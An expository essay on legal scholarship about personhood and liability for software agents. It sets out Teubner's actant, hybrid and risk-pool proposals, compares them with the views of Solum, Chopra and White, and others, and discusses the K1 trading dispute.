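# Gunther Teubner's place in the international debate over AI legal personhood

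## What legal status does Teubner propose for software agents?

A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights or duties of its own. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. A company can own a building, sign a lease and sue a supplier, and its shareholders usually do not owe its debts. Since at least the early 1990s, legal scholars have argued over whether a computer program could also be a legal person, wholly or in part. The question matters in practice because firms now leave decisions to software agents, which are programs that decide without step-by-step instruction, and some of these decisions cause losses. If every human involved met their duties, the result may be a responsibility gap, meaning a loss that the victim bears because nobody is liable for it.

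Gunther Teubner, emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University in Frankfurt, has made one of the more detailed proposals for the legal status of software agents. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital legal subjects?"), Teubner (2018) argued that full personhood is the wrong model and that private law needs a new status for autonomous software, fitted to the role the software plays. He and Anna Beckers, a professor of private law at Maastricht University, later worked out how liability would apply, above all who pays.

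Companies matter to Teubner's argument because courts hold them to their contracts even though they have no mind or body. His summary, also titled *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (Teubner, 2019), rejects the common explanation that a company is really a group of people. Drawing on sociological systems theory, he describes a company as a chain of communications that people treat as an actor, and a software agent as a flow of information that people in commerce have begun to treat in the same way. Much of his proposal depends on a smaller legal point, that lawmakers and courts can give rights and duties to something that is not human and can choose which ones. A reader can accept this point and still doubt the sociology.

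### Three risks and three kinds of status

In *Digital Personhood?*, his English summary of the 2018 article, Teubner sorts the harms that software can cause in different social settings into three risks. The first is the autonomy risk, in which a program makes a decision on someone's behalf that turns out to be bad. Here he would treat the program as an actant with limited legal personhood. "Actant" is the sociologist Bruno Latour's word for a non-human that acts in a social setting, and limited legal personhood (in German, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) is the power to do some legally effective acts but not others. An actant could conclude contracts for its principal, the person or company it acts for, but not in its own name, and it would not pay for its own mistakes.

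The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can trace a decision to either. Teubner calls such a combination a hybrid and gives the software the status of a member. In the 2018 version, the hybrid would become the party to the contract, and a court would judge its conduct as a whole instead of calculating, often arbitrarily, who contributed what.

The network risk arises when many programs interact and neither the actor nor the chain of causes can be identified. Treating software as a person no longer helps, because there is nothing identifiable to treat as one. Teubner instead proposes a risk pool, a group of interconnected systems whose harms the members pay for collectively. Lawmakers would draw the pool's boundary wherever collective management of the risk is workable. In the 2019 summary, Teubner makes clear that membership would be compulsory,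 imposed by state order without anyone's consent.

These grades depend on the setting in which software operates, not on how capable it is. A trading program that manages one client's portfolio for an investment firm is an actant. The same program is part of a risk pool when it runs on an exchange among thousands of others and their interacting orders cause a crash. Teubner explicitly rejects mind, soul, empathy and intelligence as criteria, and holds that an algorithm becomes an actor through the transactions in which it takes part.

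### When software counts as acting

Not every program that takes part in a transaction makes decisions in the relevant sense, so there has to be a threshold. Teubner sets it at decision under uncertainty and breaks it into three conditions:

1. The software's programming requires it to choose between alternatives.
2. It must make the choice by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain the choice afterwards nor predict it beforehand, and can only correct it after the event.

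A vending machine fails the first condition. A conventional route planner that weighs travel time against tolls meets the first two, but its programmer can reconstruct why it picked a given road, so it fails the third. A trading system that learns from news and social media could meet all three.

Teubner deliberately sets a low threshold for counting software as autonomous. Other scholars have proposed that it must act rationally, learn by itself or rewrite its own program, and some have asked for consciousness or a digital conscience. Teubner thinks liability law needs much less than this, because a victim's compensation should not depend on whether the program or a programmer makes the next correction to the code. His own wording has also become more modest. In the English summary, he described autonomous agents as programs that "pursue their own goals", which raises questions about minds,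 but his three conditions of 2019 omit that phrase.

The third condition is a little hard to reconcile with the claim that only the role matters, since it concerns what a programmer can know about the system. It seems best to read the proposal as having two stages, in which the test determines whether the software acts at all and the role then determines which status it gets. As the condition is worded, a program could lose its status without any change to its code if engineers learned to explain its choices. The question would then be the ordinary one of whether a human was at fault.

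*AI-powered investments* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports a Singapore dispute, *B2C2 v Quoine*, over trades that an algorithmic system had made by mistake. Because the system was "largely deterministic", the judge looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing it. The commentary notes that the result could differ where a system operates independently of its programmers, as in Teubner's third condition.

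### What limited legal personhood would be for

Teubner gives the status three uses, all of them on behalf of a principal.

Teubner first considers contracts. He argues that the software itself makes the declaration of intent that a contract requires, and that this declaration binds the principal, as a human representative's would. On the prevailing German view, only a human can make such a declaration, so when a program negotiates and accepts an offer, lawyers treat the declaration as the operator's own. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction where the operator neither controlled nor foresaw the terms. He also finds an inconsistency among defenders of the prevailing view who invoke human dignity and free will against any legal status for software. If delegating such decisions to algorithms really offended the constitution, he replies, it should be banned, but these scholars allow it and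 then reason as if no delegation had taken place.

Teubner argues that software can make a binding declaration without being aware of doing so, because German courts stopped insisting on actual awareness some time ago. The Federal Court of Justice looks at whether others may take the conduct as a binding declaration, and whether the person making it should have recognised this. He argues that a program can include knowledge of such social norms.

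Teubner's argument is strongest for the second use, performing a contract that the principal has already made. Under § 278 of the German Civil Code, a party to a contract is liable for the people it uses to perform it. Suppose a bank owes a client careful management of an account and gives the job to an employee, who breaches that duty. The bank is liable, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. If a software agent makes the same error, only a breach by the bank itself counts, because on the prevailing view software cannot be a helper in the sense of § 278. If the bank can prove that it committed no breach, the client gets nothing. Teubner says this violates the principle of equal treatment, under which a principal cannot escape liability for an error by giving the task to software instead of a human. He expects this gap in liability to grow as firms delegate more of their performance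 to software.

This argument for liability is hard to fault, but it is less clear that it establishes personhood, because Teubner must also assume that only something with legal capacity can be a helper under § 278. A legislature could remove that requirement by extending the rule to software directly.

The third use concerns civil wrongs outside contract, for instance when a program violates a stranger's rights of personality or competes unfairly. Existing rules base liability on misconduct by the operator, the manufacturer or the programmer. If the software had limited legal personhood, its own decision could be the wrongful act, and the operator would be liable for it.

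### Why he rejects strict liability

Most German authors who see a liability gap outside contract law want to close it with strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm from a dangerous thing or activity even if nobody acted wrongly. Teubner thinks this fails to address the problem, although it looks simpler than his scheme because it requires no new legal status.

Teubner argues that strict liability is suited to dangerous objects whose use is lawful because it is socially useful. Such objects are dangerous because they can physically malfunction. With a software agent, the danger is that a decision proves wrong even though the computer works perfectly. The central question is then whether the decision was unlawful, which strict liability does not address. In cases about personality rights or unfair competition, a court can answer that question only by weighing the interests on both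 sides. Strict liability rules also usually exclude purely financial loss or cover only a few protected interests, such as life and property, while much of the harm from software agents is financial.

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, add that strict liability would put the whole burden on the operator even when programmers, producers or an entire industry created the risk. They also warn that in finance it would lead to a flood of claims, because the operator would have to pay for every loss, lawful or not. This warning is consistent with the criticism that existing strict liability rules are too narrow to cover financial harm, since a new rule extended to cover it would turn every losing trade into a claim unless it also required the trade to be wrongful.

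Teubner's proposal would still hold the principal strictly liable, without any fault of its own, but only if the software's conduct amounts to a breach.

### Who pays under the three liability regimes

Beckers and Teubner developed the payment rules in their book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022) and condensed them in the 2023 article. Each later regime in the table applies only to cases that the earlier ones do not cover.

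| Regime and status | Conditions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability (actant) | Someone delegates a task that requires autonomous decisions; the software acts wrongfully in a way no programmer could foresee or explain; the act breaches a duty in contract or tort; it causes the damage | The user alone |
| Enterprise liability (hybrid) | Humans and software cooperate and reach an unlawful decision; their work is too intertwined to assign the decision or trace individual causes; the joint decision provably caused the damage | The producer first, with recourse against the other participants |
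| Fund liability (risk pool) | Interconnected algorithmic decisions breach a duty and together cause damage | A fund, financed by the industry and run by a regulator |

The first regime is a form of vicarious liability, in which one party pays for a wrong committed by another acting on its behalf. Other scholars have objected that it is unfair to make the user bear all the liability. Beckers and Teubner reply that the user chose to delegate and so took on the risk that delegation creates. Manufacturers create other risks, which product liability still covers. Compensation follows the normal rules of contract and tort, so it can include financial loss.

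Their example for the second regime is partly invented. It draws on the Panama Papers, leaked documents on offshore companies that an international group of journalists searched with software. In the example, the investigation accuses an innocent company, even though the software sorted the documents as designed and the journalists checked its output carefully. The company could sue the central member of the network, which might be the news organisation or the maker of the software. The members would then divide the damages according to how much each profited from the network and controlled it. The rule sounds fair, but it leaves courts to assess benefit and control, which are hard to measure, and the victim has to work out who is central before suing anyone.

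The third regime addresses events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when similarly programmed trading algorithms on the US market reinforced one another's moves. Beckers and Teubner would have users and producers of such algorithms pay a small market access fee, scaled to market share, into a fund. Investors could claim compensation from the fund only if the algorithms broke a rule, not for losses from ordinary volatility. The regulator could also order changes to the trading system, such as a built-in slowdown. The model is the US Superfund, which pays to clean up environmental damage.

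Teubner has changed his position on hybrids and risk pools since 2018, but hardly on actants. In the English summary, he wrote that all three solutions confer limited legal personhood. In 2023 Beckers and Teubner reserved it for software acting as an agent. His position on hybrids has changed the most. According to Tomàs Gabriel García-Micó's review, the 2022 book would give limited capacity to the network of people and software, not to the algorithms in it. In the 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner mention a hybrid with its own rights and duties as a future option but prefer to treat the software as one node in a network whose members are liable.

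The German version of the book, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (Beckers and Teubner 2024), takes up both ideas. It proposes network liability under current law and recognizing hybrids as full legal subjects under a future law. So Teubner rejects full personhood for software alone but is willing to consider it for a combination that includes human beings. The book also adds generative AI to its cases, with ChatGPT as the example, and keeps limited legal personhood for the same three uses as before.

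### The K1 case

Beckers and Teubner illustrate the first regime with a real dispute over an automated trading system. The system, K1, came from the Austrian company 42.cx and scanned news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict movements in US stock futures. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) recounts from court filings that Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris introduced K1 to Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, over lunch in Dubai in March 2017. Li eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own money and the rest borrowed.

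On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures after predicting that the index would rise. US inflation figures came out higher than expected, and the index fell. When the fall reached 1.4 per cent, it triggered the stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses, and the position was closed at a loss of $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. Li's side claimed about $23 million.

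Beckers and Teubner first ask whether Costa breached his own duties as an investment intermediary. If Li cannot prove that he did, they turn to K1. In their account, Costa had promised to manage Li's portfolio and delegated the work to K1. They classify the stop-loss order as an unlawful decision by the algorithm. Costa would therefore be liable for K1's breach just as he would be for an employee's, and Li could recover his financial loss. K1 would pay nothing. It needs only the capacity to perform Costa's contractual duties, and therefore to breach them. Beckers and Teubner think courts could grant this capacity without legislation, as courts have done for some associations of people.

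The actual lawsuit arose from a contract between two companies, Tyndaris and Li's investment vehicle VWM. According to Simmons & Simmons, whose commentary draws on the parties' pleadings, Tyndaris sued first, in the English High Court, for roughly $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. A claim of that kind depends on what people at Tyndaris told Li, so K1's legal status would not affect the outcome. The pleadings also raised whether Tyndaris had used K1 as a prudent professional manager would, which is again about human conduct.

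A more serious problem with the example is that the parties disagreed about whether K1 chose the stop-loss at all. Li says he was told that K1 would set it daily by its own learning. Costa denies this and says he told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that K1 was not designed to decide on stop-losses and only produced signals about market sentiment, which Tyndaris could choose whether to act on. If Costa and Mattes are right, a human made the decision that Beckers and Teubner treat as K1's wrongful act. Their third condition, that no programmer could foresee or explain the act, would then fail, and the case would be one of ordinary negligence.

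Even on Li's account, the fourth condition needs more argument than they give it, because someone would have to say what a competent trading system should have done that morning. His lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate" because the market bounced back so soon, but a stop-loss is not a breach of duty just because it looks bad by the afternoon. Tyndaris also maintained that it had never guaranteed a profit.

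The trial was due in the first half or middle of 2020. No judgment or settlement seems to have become public, so it is unclear what happened to the case. K1 would be an example of the responsibility gap that Beckers and Teubner describe only if a court had found that Tyndaris neither misled Li nor managed his account carelessly, and that K1 itself set the stop-loss incorrectly.

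## How does his ground for personhood differ from Solum's?

Teubner gives software a legal status because of the role it plays in transactions. A quarter century earlier, the American law professor Lawrence Solum took a similar view in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), but only for some of the rights a legal person can have. He noted that different kinds of legal person have different bundles of rights and duties, and he examined two such bundles, the powers of a trustee and the individual rights in the US Constitution. Philosophers were deadlocked over whether a machine could think, and Solum hoped a concrete legal case would show which of their arguments made a practical difference.

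### An AI as trustee

A trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit, on terms set by the person who created the trust. Solum imagines a program taking over this job in stages. At first it places investments, pays the beneficiaries and files tax returns, while a human trustee makes the decisions. Once it invests better than people do, the creators of trusts start instructing the human trustee to follow its advice. Finally someone names the program itself as trustee, to save the human's fee or to avoid the risk of embezzlement. US law already let companies and governments act as trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human, although those bodies have human managers. Solum thought courts should ask first whether the program was competent.

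One objection is that a program cannot take responsibility, because it can neither compensate anyone nor suffer punishment. Solum answers that a program with no money of its own could still buy insurance against careless investment, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could, so the beneficiaries would recover their losses. Insurers may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, however, and nobody can jail a program. Solum replies that if punishment is meant to deter, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring, and its honesty is a reason to prefer it. He is less confident if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson, since neither makes much sense for a program. But he points out that companies raise a similar difficulty and are legal persons anyway. His reply about theft works only for fairly simple programs, and he concedes in a footnote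 that a sufficiently intelligent one might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information obtained from other programs.

The other objection is that a trustee must exercise judgment as well as follow rules. A trust might require investment in Imperial Russian bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. A beneficiary might unexpectedly need more income, leaving less for whoever is to inherit the capital, and the trustee would have to decide what is fair. Or someone might sue, and the trustee would have to decide whether to settle and whether its own lawyers were running up the bill. Solum answers that careful drafting can keep many of these decisions away from the program, and that human trustees often make them badly. Judging by the software of 1992, he did not expect programs to handle complex new situations soon, but he did not treat this as a permanent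 limit.

Because a human substitute could take over when trouble arose, the human might seem to have been the real trustee all along. Solum finds this strange, because a program might run thousands of trusts and need the substitute for only a few, or none. He compares the situation to one in which a person makes a friend the trustee and agrees that someone else will step in if there is a lawsuit. If no lawsuit comes, nobody would say that the unknown replacement had been the trustee.

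Solum found that existing law had no category of trustee for simple trusts only, so a program would have to be competent to run trusts in general. He thought lawmakers could create a limited-purpose trustee, as long as there was a procedure for handling unexpected problems. This is close to Teubner's limited legal personhood, but it goes further in that a trustee holds title to the trust property and is liable for its own breaches, whereas Teubner's actant acts only for a principal, and the principal is liable.

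### An AI that claims constitutional rights

In Solum's other case, an AI claims in court that nobody may own it under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Solum asks whether an AI should have constitutional rights for its own sake, so he sets aside easier arguments for those rights, such as that protecting an AI's speech would give people useful information.

Some people would object to AI personhood because an AI is not human. One possible answer is that companies already have constitutional rights, including free speech, but Solum puts little weight on this because a company's rights may simply stand in for those of its shareholders. He replies instead that our concept of a person comes from a world in which every person we have met was human, and that it could change if people dealt every day with AIs that had many human qualities. He thinks that refusing rights to an AI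 just because granting them would not serve human interests resembles a slave owner's reasoning. But he admits that he has no answer for someone who believes that we ultimately protect people simply because they are human.

Most of Solum's discussion concerns the objection that an AI would lack something essential: a soul, consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), feelings, interests or free will. He excludes arguments about souls and about what makes a life good, because he thinks judges in a society with many religions and philosophies should give reasons that all citizens can accept. On free will, he answers that human actions have causes too, and that an action is free if it results from conscious reasoning, which an AI might also be capable of.

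On consciousness, intentionality and feelings, Solum replies that we cannot look inside other people's minds either, and have to judge by what they do and say. He imagines an AI testifying that it is conscious while its owner's lawyer insists that it is only simulating consciousness. He thinks jurors would be influenced by their everyday experience with AIs. But he also gives weight to the processes that produce the behaviour. If scientists had a well-confirmed theory of consciousness and found that an AI produced only the outward signs, there would be good reason not to treat it as conscious. If its behaviour and the processes behind it both resembled ours, there would be very good reason to treat it as a person.

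The last objection is that an AI should be property because someone made it. On John Locke's theory, people own what their labour produces. Solum replies that parents do not own their children, even if we say they made them. Whether an AI can be property depends on whether it is a person, so the argument about ownership gives no separate reason to deny it personhood.

Solum concluded that an AI's inner life matters to whether it should have constitutional rights, but not to whether it can be a trustee. He left open whether any AI should receive either status, and thought nobody could answer that until daily life with AI made the question urgent.

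### Personhood as a way of coping with uncertainty

Teubner (2007), in *Rights of Non-humans?*, a lecture version of an article from the previous year, starts with the 1522 trial of rats in a church court in Autun for destroying barley crops. Their lawyer won on procedural grounds because the court could not decide how long to give the rats to appear. Teubner argues that which non-humans count as actors depends on how a society is organised, not on scientific progress.

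Teubner thinks people treat non-humans as persons because it lets them act when they do not know what the other will do. Suppose you play chess against a computer. You cannot work out its next move from its circuits, so you treat it as an opponent with choices. Each of you could make different moves, and your move depends on how you expect it to reply, while its reply depends on your move. Sociologists call this double contingency. It does not arise with a falling rock, which does not respond to your plans. Treating the computer as an opponent does not make it predictable, but you can make a move, watch the response and learn from it without knowing what caused it. Teubner uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example and thinks contracts with software work in the same way.

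Teubner bases his account of companies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that something becomes an actor when the society around it treats it as one. A state, for example, is an actor because other states deal with it as one. Luhmann limited the idea to human beings and social systems such as organisations, because he thought artificial intelligence manipulated symbols without forming meaning. Teubner sees no compelling reason for this limit.

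Teubner takes a lower threshold from Latour's concept of the actant. An actant has to resist, meaning that existing knowledge cannot settle how it will behave, but it does not need to understand or reflect. Where a transaction requires more, people can contribute the missing communication skills and form a hybrid with the actant. But Latour seems to admit natural objects of every kind, which Teubner finds too broad. Teubner requires a capacity to deal with "proto-meaning", which he thinks adaptable software agents and domesticated animals have.

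Teubner also disagrees with Latour about who decides whether to admit new actors. Latour imagines a single collective making that decision, while Teubner thinks law, politics and the economy each apply their own criteria. He points out that social movements are powerful in politics without being legal persons. Similarly, a software agent might gain entry to some markets, and perhaps to the courts, but not to politics or religion.

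If society makes the actor, an actor does not need a mind, a soul or empathy. People may assume that their partner in an exchange has these qualities, but the assumption can be a fiction as long as the exchange continues. Teubner compares this to prayer, in which people communicate with God whatever God's "reality status". He does not discuss the capacity to suffer, but it would be unnecessary for the same reason.

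Proto-meaning fits this account less well because it sounds like a property of the thing itself. Teubner does not define the term, but Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) suggest in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, a survey of the literature on legal personhood for software, that he probably means understanding in a functional sense. For example, a dog understands a command to lie down without knowing any human language. On that reading, one could test for proto-meaning by observing behaviour, without asking about consciousness.

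### What about animals?

It is fair to call Teubner's theory non-moral for software, because he does not propose legal status for the software's benefit. He calls software agents "aggressive new action centers" and says that society needs to defend itself against them. But he thinks animals receive rights so that society can protect them from its own destructiveness, which is a moral purpose or very close to one. So "non-moral" describes how something qualifies as an actor in his theory, but not every reason for giving it rights.

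Teubner does not fully explain why lawmakers should protect animals but restrain software. Domesticated animals and adaptable software both meet his threshold, and double contingency gives no reason to treat them differently. To justify the difference, he would need to add that an animal can be harmed in a way that matters for its own sake, which is a claim about the animal and not about how people deal with it.

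### Bora's response

The sociologist of law Alfons Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* ("Communication addresses as digital legal subjects"), largely supports Teubner's proposal for software. He agrees that lawyers should look at communication instead of searching for a human will, and would take this further. He thinks the useful question is to whom people can ultimately attribute a message. He finds a clue in words such as "I" and "you", whose reference changes with the speaker. If a program takes its turn in a conversation and "I" then refers to the program, it can be the source of the message whether or not it has a will.

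This avoids the puzzle about proto-meaning, but the threshold seems too low to decide liability. A chatbot reciting a script could say "I" and take its turn. Lawyers would still need something like Teubner's test of decision under uncertainty to distinguish that chatbot from a program that makes choices. Bora leaves them to work out where liability should fall.

He also has two reservations. He would speak of "modalities" of autonomy instead of degrees, because degrees raise the problem of what scale to use. More seriously, he doubts that what happens in computer networks should be described as "action", since an action requires an actor and some of these cases have none. A court can choose where to stop tracing causes, but this does not turn the flow of communication into a collective actor. The criticism seems right, and it is easier to reconcile with the narrower position that Beckers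 and Teubner later took.

### Where Solum and Teubner part ways

Solum is as pragmatic as Teubner about the trustee. He asks whether the program can do the job, and rejects the idea that trusteeship has an essence beyond the purposes for which people use it. Both men refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps to predict its behavior. Teubner thinks his account is similar but broader, because it does not assume that anyone acts rationally.

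Even so, Solum and Teubner want a legal status for different reasons. Solum's limited-purpose trustee would save fees and reduce the risk of theft, and an entirely predictable program might do both very well. Teubner wants a legal status for software because its decisions are hard to predict and somebody has to answer for them. His later test would exclude the predictable program because a programmer could foresee its choices.

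They differ more sharply over constitutional rights. If an AI behaved as if it were conscious and scientists then established that it was not, Solum would see a strong reason to deny it these rights. For Teubner nothing need change, because people could go on dealing with the AI as before. If an AI were conscious but nobody communicated with it, Solum would count its experience in its favour, while Teubner's theory would give no reason to consider the AI at all. His theory therefore cannot be used to decide whether an AI deserves protection for its own sake. This matters little for his proposal on contracts and liability, where the AI's own interests are not at stake.

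### How other writers have classified them

Koops and colleagues treat Solum's article as the starting point of the debate and arrange the later literature around his two cases. They discuss proposals to let software conclude contracts, which follow from the trustee case, as limited personhood. They place Teubner with the writers who build on the constitutional case, under a heading about whether accountability leads towards full personhood.

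This is a slightly odd place for him, and he would fit better in their limited-personhood group. They themselves summarise him as not requiring full legal status and allowing for gradations, and much of his lecture is about contracts. They also report that Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, whom they place in the limited-personhood group, drew on Teubner in arguing that the law could recognise software's independent actions as a social fact.

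Koops and colleagues are closer to Solum on rights. They think software without consciousness should not have rights that presuppose an ability to reflect on its actions, and for the same reason should not be held liable for culpable wrongdoing. Teubner would disagree only in part about liability, since in his scheme the software's conduct can be wrongful without consciousness, but the principal pays.

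Beckers and Teubner list Solum among those who would make algorithms directly liable as electronic persons, a proposed status under which a machine would hold rights and assets and pay for its own wrongs. This has some basis, because Solum says that an insured AI could in effect take on both a trustee's duty of care and the liability for breaching it. But he says so in reply to an objection and never recommends the status. He assumes that another legal person, such as a company, would own the AI, and he gives it no assets of its own to pay with. Teubner described Solum's position more accurately in a footnote to the 2007 lecture, where he credits him with an argument for partial personhood. In the K1 dispute, Solum's analysis would make K1's insurer pay if K1 had been a trustee and had invested carelessly. Otherwise, it would point to the manufacturer if the system had malfunctioned.

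## Do Chopra and White reach the same result through agency law?

Teubner wants a new legal status for software, and Solum thought a program running only simple trusts would need one too. Samir Chopra, then a computer scientist at Brooklyn College, and Laurence White, then at Britain's Financial Services Authority, turned instead to agency law, the rules on when someone acting for another person binds that person. A sales assistant, for example, can sell a shop's goods without owning them or asking the owner about each sale. In *Artificial Agents* (2004), Chopra and White argued that the same rules could cover software, and that it was "not necessary or desirable" to make software a legal person to explain its contracts.

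### Contracts that no human has seen

A contract traditionally needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend to be legally bound. If a shop's software settles a price with a customer and nobody at the shop knows about the sale, it is hard to say what the shop agreed to. Chopra and White compare five approaches to this problem. Suppose a shop allows its software to sell a laptop for any price above $800. The software sells one for $900, a price nobody at the shop had foreseen, and after a glitch it sells another for $9. The $900 sale binds the shop under all five approaches, but they differ over the $9 sale, which any customer would have recognised as a mistake.

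| How courts treat the software | Does the $9 sale bind the shop? | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| As the shop's tool | Yes, unless courts add a test of reasonableness | The shop may recover its loss from the designer |
| As a standing offer to the public, which customers accept by using it | No, because no customer could reasonably think the shop would agree | None specified |
| As an outward sign of what the shop intends | No, for the same reason | None specified |
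| As the shop's legal agent, without personhood | No, because the sale is outside the agent's authority | The customer may have a product liability claim against the designer |
| As a legal person and the shop's agent | No, for the same reason | The customer can sue the software itself |

Chopra and White expected courts to keep treating software as a tool for some time because doing so is convenient. But they thought this would become less realistic as software gained more freedom, and that it could be unjust to make the operator pay for every erratic act. *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Blackman 2012), a short notice of their later book, quotes an abstract that recommends agency law partly because it gives principals "better liability protection". Teubner has nearly the opposite motive, since he wants principals to pay for losses for which they now escape liability.

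Chopra and White use Dennett's intentional stance to answer the objection that software cannot intend to make a contract. On this view, you are justified in describing something as having beliefs and aims if doing so predicts its behaviour better than any other method you have. A customer haggling with a pricing program, for instance, does better to assume that it wants to clear its stock by Friday than to study its code. Chopra and White do not see how a court could proceed otherwise. They hold that software has the necessary intention if it can do what a sale requires, such as emailing the buyer the correct details and updating the seller's records.

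Chopra and White also distinguish autonomy from unpredictability. A good employee uses her own judgement within limits that everyone understands, and they think software can do the same. Under Teubner's test, by contrast, software acts only if no programmer could have predicted its choice. The two views are compatible up to a point, because a price of $900 can surprise the programmer without seeming odd to the customer. But Chopra and White could accept a fully predictable program as an agent, which Teubner's test rules out.

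### Knowledge and harm

Agency law also treats some of what an agent knows as known to the principal. To apply this to software, Chopra and White need an account of what a program knows. *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information* (Chopra 2012) reproduces the one from their 2011 book. On this account, a program can know something without being aware of anything. It knows a piece of information if the information is true and the program has ready access to it, can use it to do its job, and acquired it by a reliable process. Amazon's website knows your address, for example, if the address is correct, the site can retrieve it without an impossibly long computation and use it to send you books, and the address reached the database through working code and not by accident.

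Attributing a program's knowledge to the company that uses it matters most for privacy. Google used to defend its scanning of Gmail messages by pointing out that no human read them. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, rejects this defence because, if the scanning programs are Google's legal agents, they can acquire knowledge on its behalf. None of Teubner's three uses for limited legal personhood is quite like this. Knowledge attribution could also help in a case like *B2C2 v Quoine*, by letting a court ask what the trading program knew instead of what its programmer had been thinking.

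Chopra relies on vicarious liability for harm. He invokes it as *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") in *Computer Programs Are People, Too* (The Nation, 2014). Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) considers vicarious liability alongside rules that treat software as an instrument, and has separate sections on the liability of suppliers and of the software itself. If K1 was acting as Tyndaris's agent and wrongly set the stop-loss, Tyndaris would pay, much as it would under Beckers and Teubner's scheme.

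### Must an agent be a person?

Teubner holds that software needs limited legal personhood before it can bind a principal. Chopra and White disagree, and their main evidence is Roman law, under which slaves were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. Chopra (2014), in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, writes that agency without personhood "will do just fine", although he concedes that most legal systems now require an agent to be a person. In the United States, the Restatement of agency law, a summary that courts often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Chopra and White's approach would therefore also require a change in the law, though a smaller one than Teubner's.

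Much of this disagreement is about the word "person". Chopra and White reserve it for something with legal rights and obligations, and Teubner's actant has neither when it makes a contract. It has only the power to bind someone else, which Chopra and White also give their legal agent. Chopra calls such an agent's position "limited legal subjecthood", a term that would also fit Teubner's status quite well.

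How much legal personhood matters in practice depends on the legal system. In Anglo-American law, the principal only has to be willing for the agent to bind it, and even children can make some contracts for adults that they could not make for themselves. However, an agent must be of sound mind and understand what it is doing, and Chopra and White admit that courts would have to adapt this rule for software. Some other legal systems require a contract between principal and agent, which software could not make in its own name. There, they say, lawmakers would have to consider personhood or adopt the Anglo-American rule. German law requires a representative to make its own declaration of intent, and Teubner uses limited legal personhood to overcome this difficulty for software. Limited personhood may therefore be useful to a German court even if an English court could manage without it.

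For the customer, the outcome should usually be the same. If the software stays within its authority, the customer has a contract with the principal on either view. If it exceeds its authority and the principal is not bound, the customer has no useful claim against the software, because Chopra and White's agent cannot be sued and Teubner's actant would have no money. The customer would have a useful claim only if the software were a legal person with its own assets. Chopra and White think customers lose little by not having this claim, because they rarely rely on the right to sue a human agent for exceeding his or her authority.

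Legal scholars have applied agency law to much more capable software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the economic theory of principals and agents to analyse AI systems that browse the internet and carry out complex tasks. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use it to identify potential problems and then ask how computer science could solve them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and his coauthors to impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Even without legal personhood, this goes further than Teubner does for actants, because the AI, not its principal, would bear the duties.

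### How far each would go

In a chapter of the 2011 book, Chopra and White distinguish dependent from independent legal persons. A dependent person, such as a company or a small child, needs someone else to exercise some or all of its rights, while an independent one, such as an adult of sound mind, does not. They conclude that software could in principle become either. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, complains that most respondents to the book concentrated on this speculative chapter, which risked giving the impression that he and White were advocating personhood. The publisher's description also presents them as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent". He says that courts might already treat software as a person for contracts, but that agency law alone gives "the same outcomes" for now.

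Teubner's actant can act, but the rights and duties belong to its principal, so it fits neither category. It differs from a company, which has rights and duties of its own but needs people to act for it.

Chopra and White expect the case for personhood to grow as software plays a larger part in social and economic life. In passages from the book that appear in Chopra (2013), *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, they suggest that software may become a person only if it forms personal relationships with people, as a companion robot might. They also list practical considerations, such as whether software can control money, whether principals could afford to give it enough capital, and whether it would need insurance or an official register. They think that if software came to hold significant executive power, refusing it personhood would achieve only "a chauvinistic preservation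 of a special status for biological creatures like us". That seems too quick, since a society might have good reasons to keep such power with people it can vote out or imprison.

Teubner rejects full personhood for software alone, but his theory does not rule it out permanently. If software's role determines its legal status, he would need a further reason to withhold a fuller status from software that traded on its own account. Chopra and White draw on autopoietic legal theory, which applies systems theory to law and which Teubner helped to develop, to suggest that software might become a candidate for personhood simply by taking part in contracts. Teubner's position is more convincing as a view about what software does for people now than as a principle.

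### Auer's reply to Teubner

Chopra and White discuss only Anglo-American law, so they do not settle whether German law needs the legal status Teubner proposes. The German legal scholar Marietta Auer (2019) argues in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software agents with legal capacity") that it does not. She begins with Teubner's sociology, arguing that even if algorithms do communicate, it does not follow that they should have legal capacity, since otherwise ecosystems would need it too. She would rather give it to forests, ponds and mudflats than to algorithms. This is a good objection to moving directly from sociology to law, but it does not address Teubner's practical arguments about contracts and liability.

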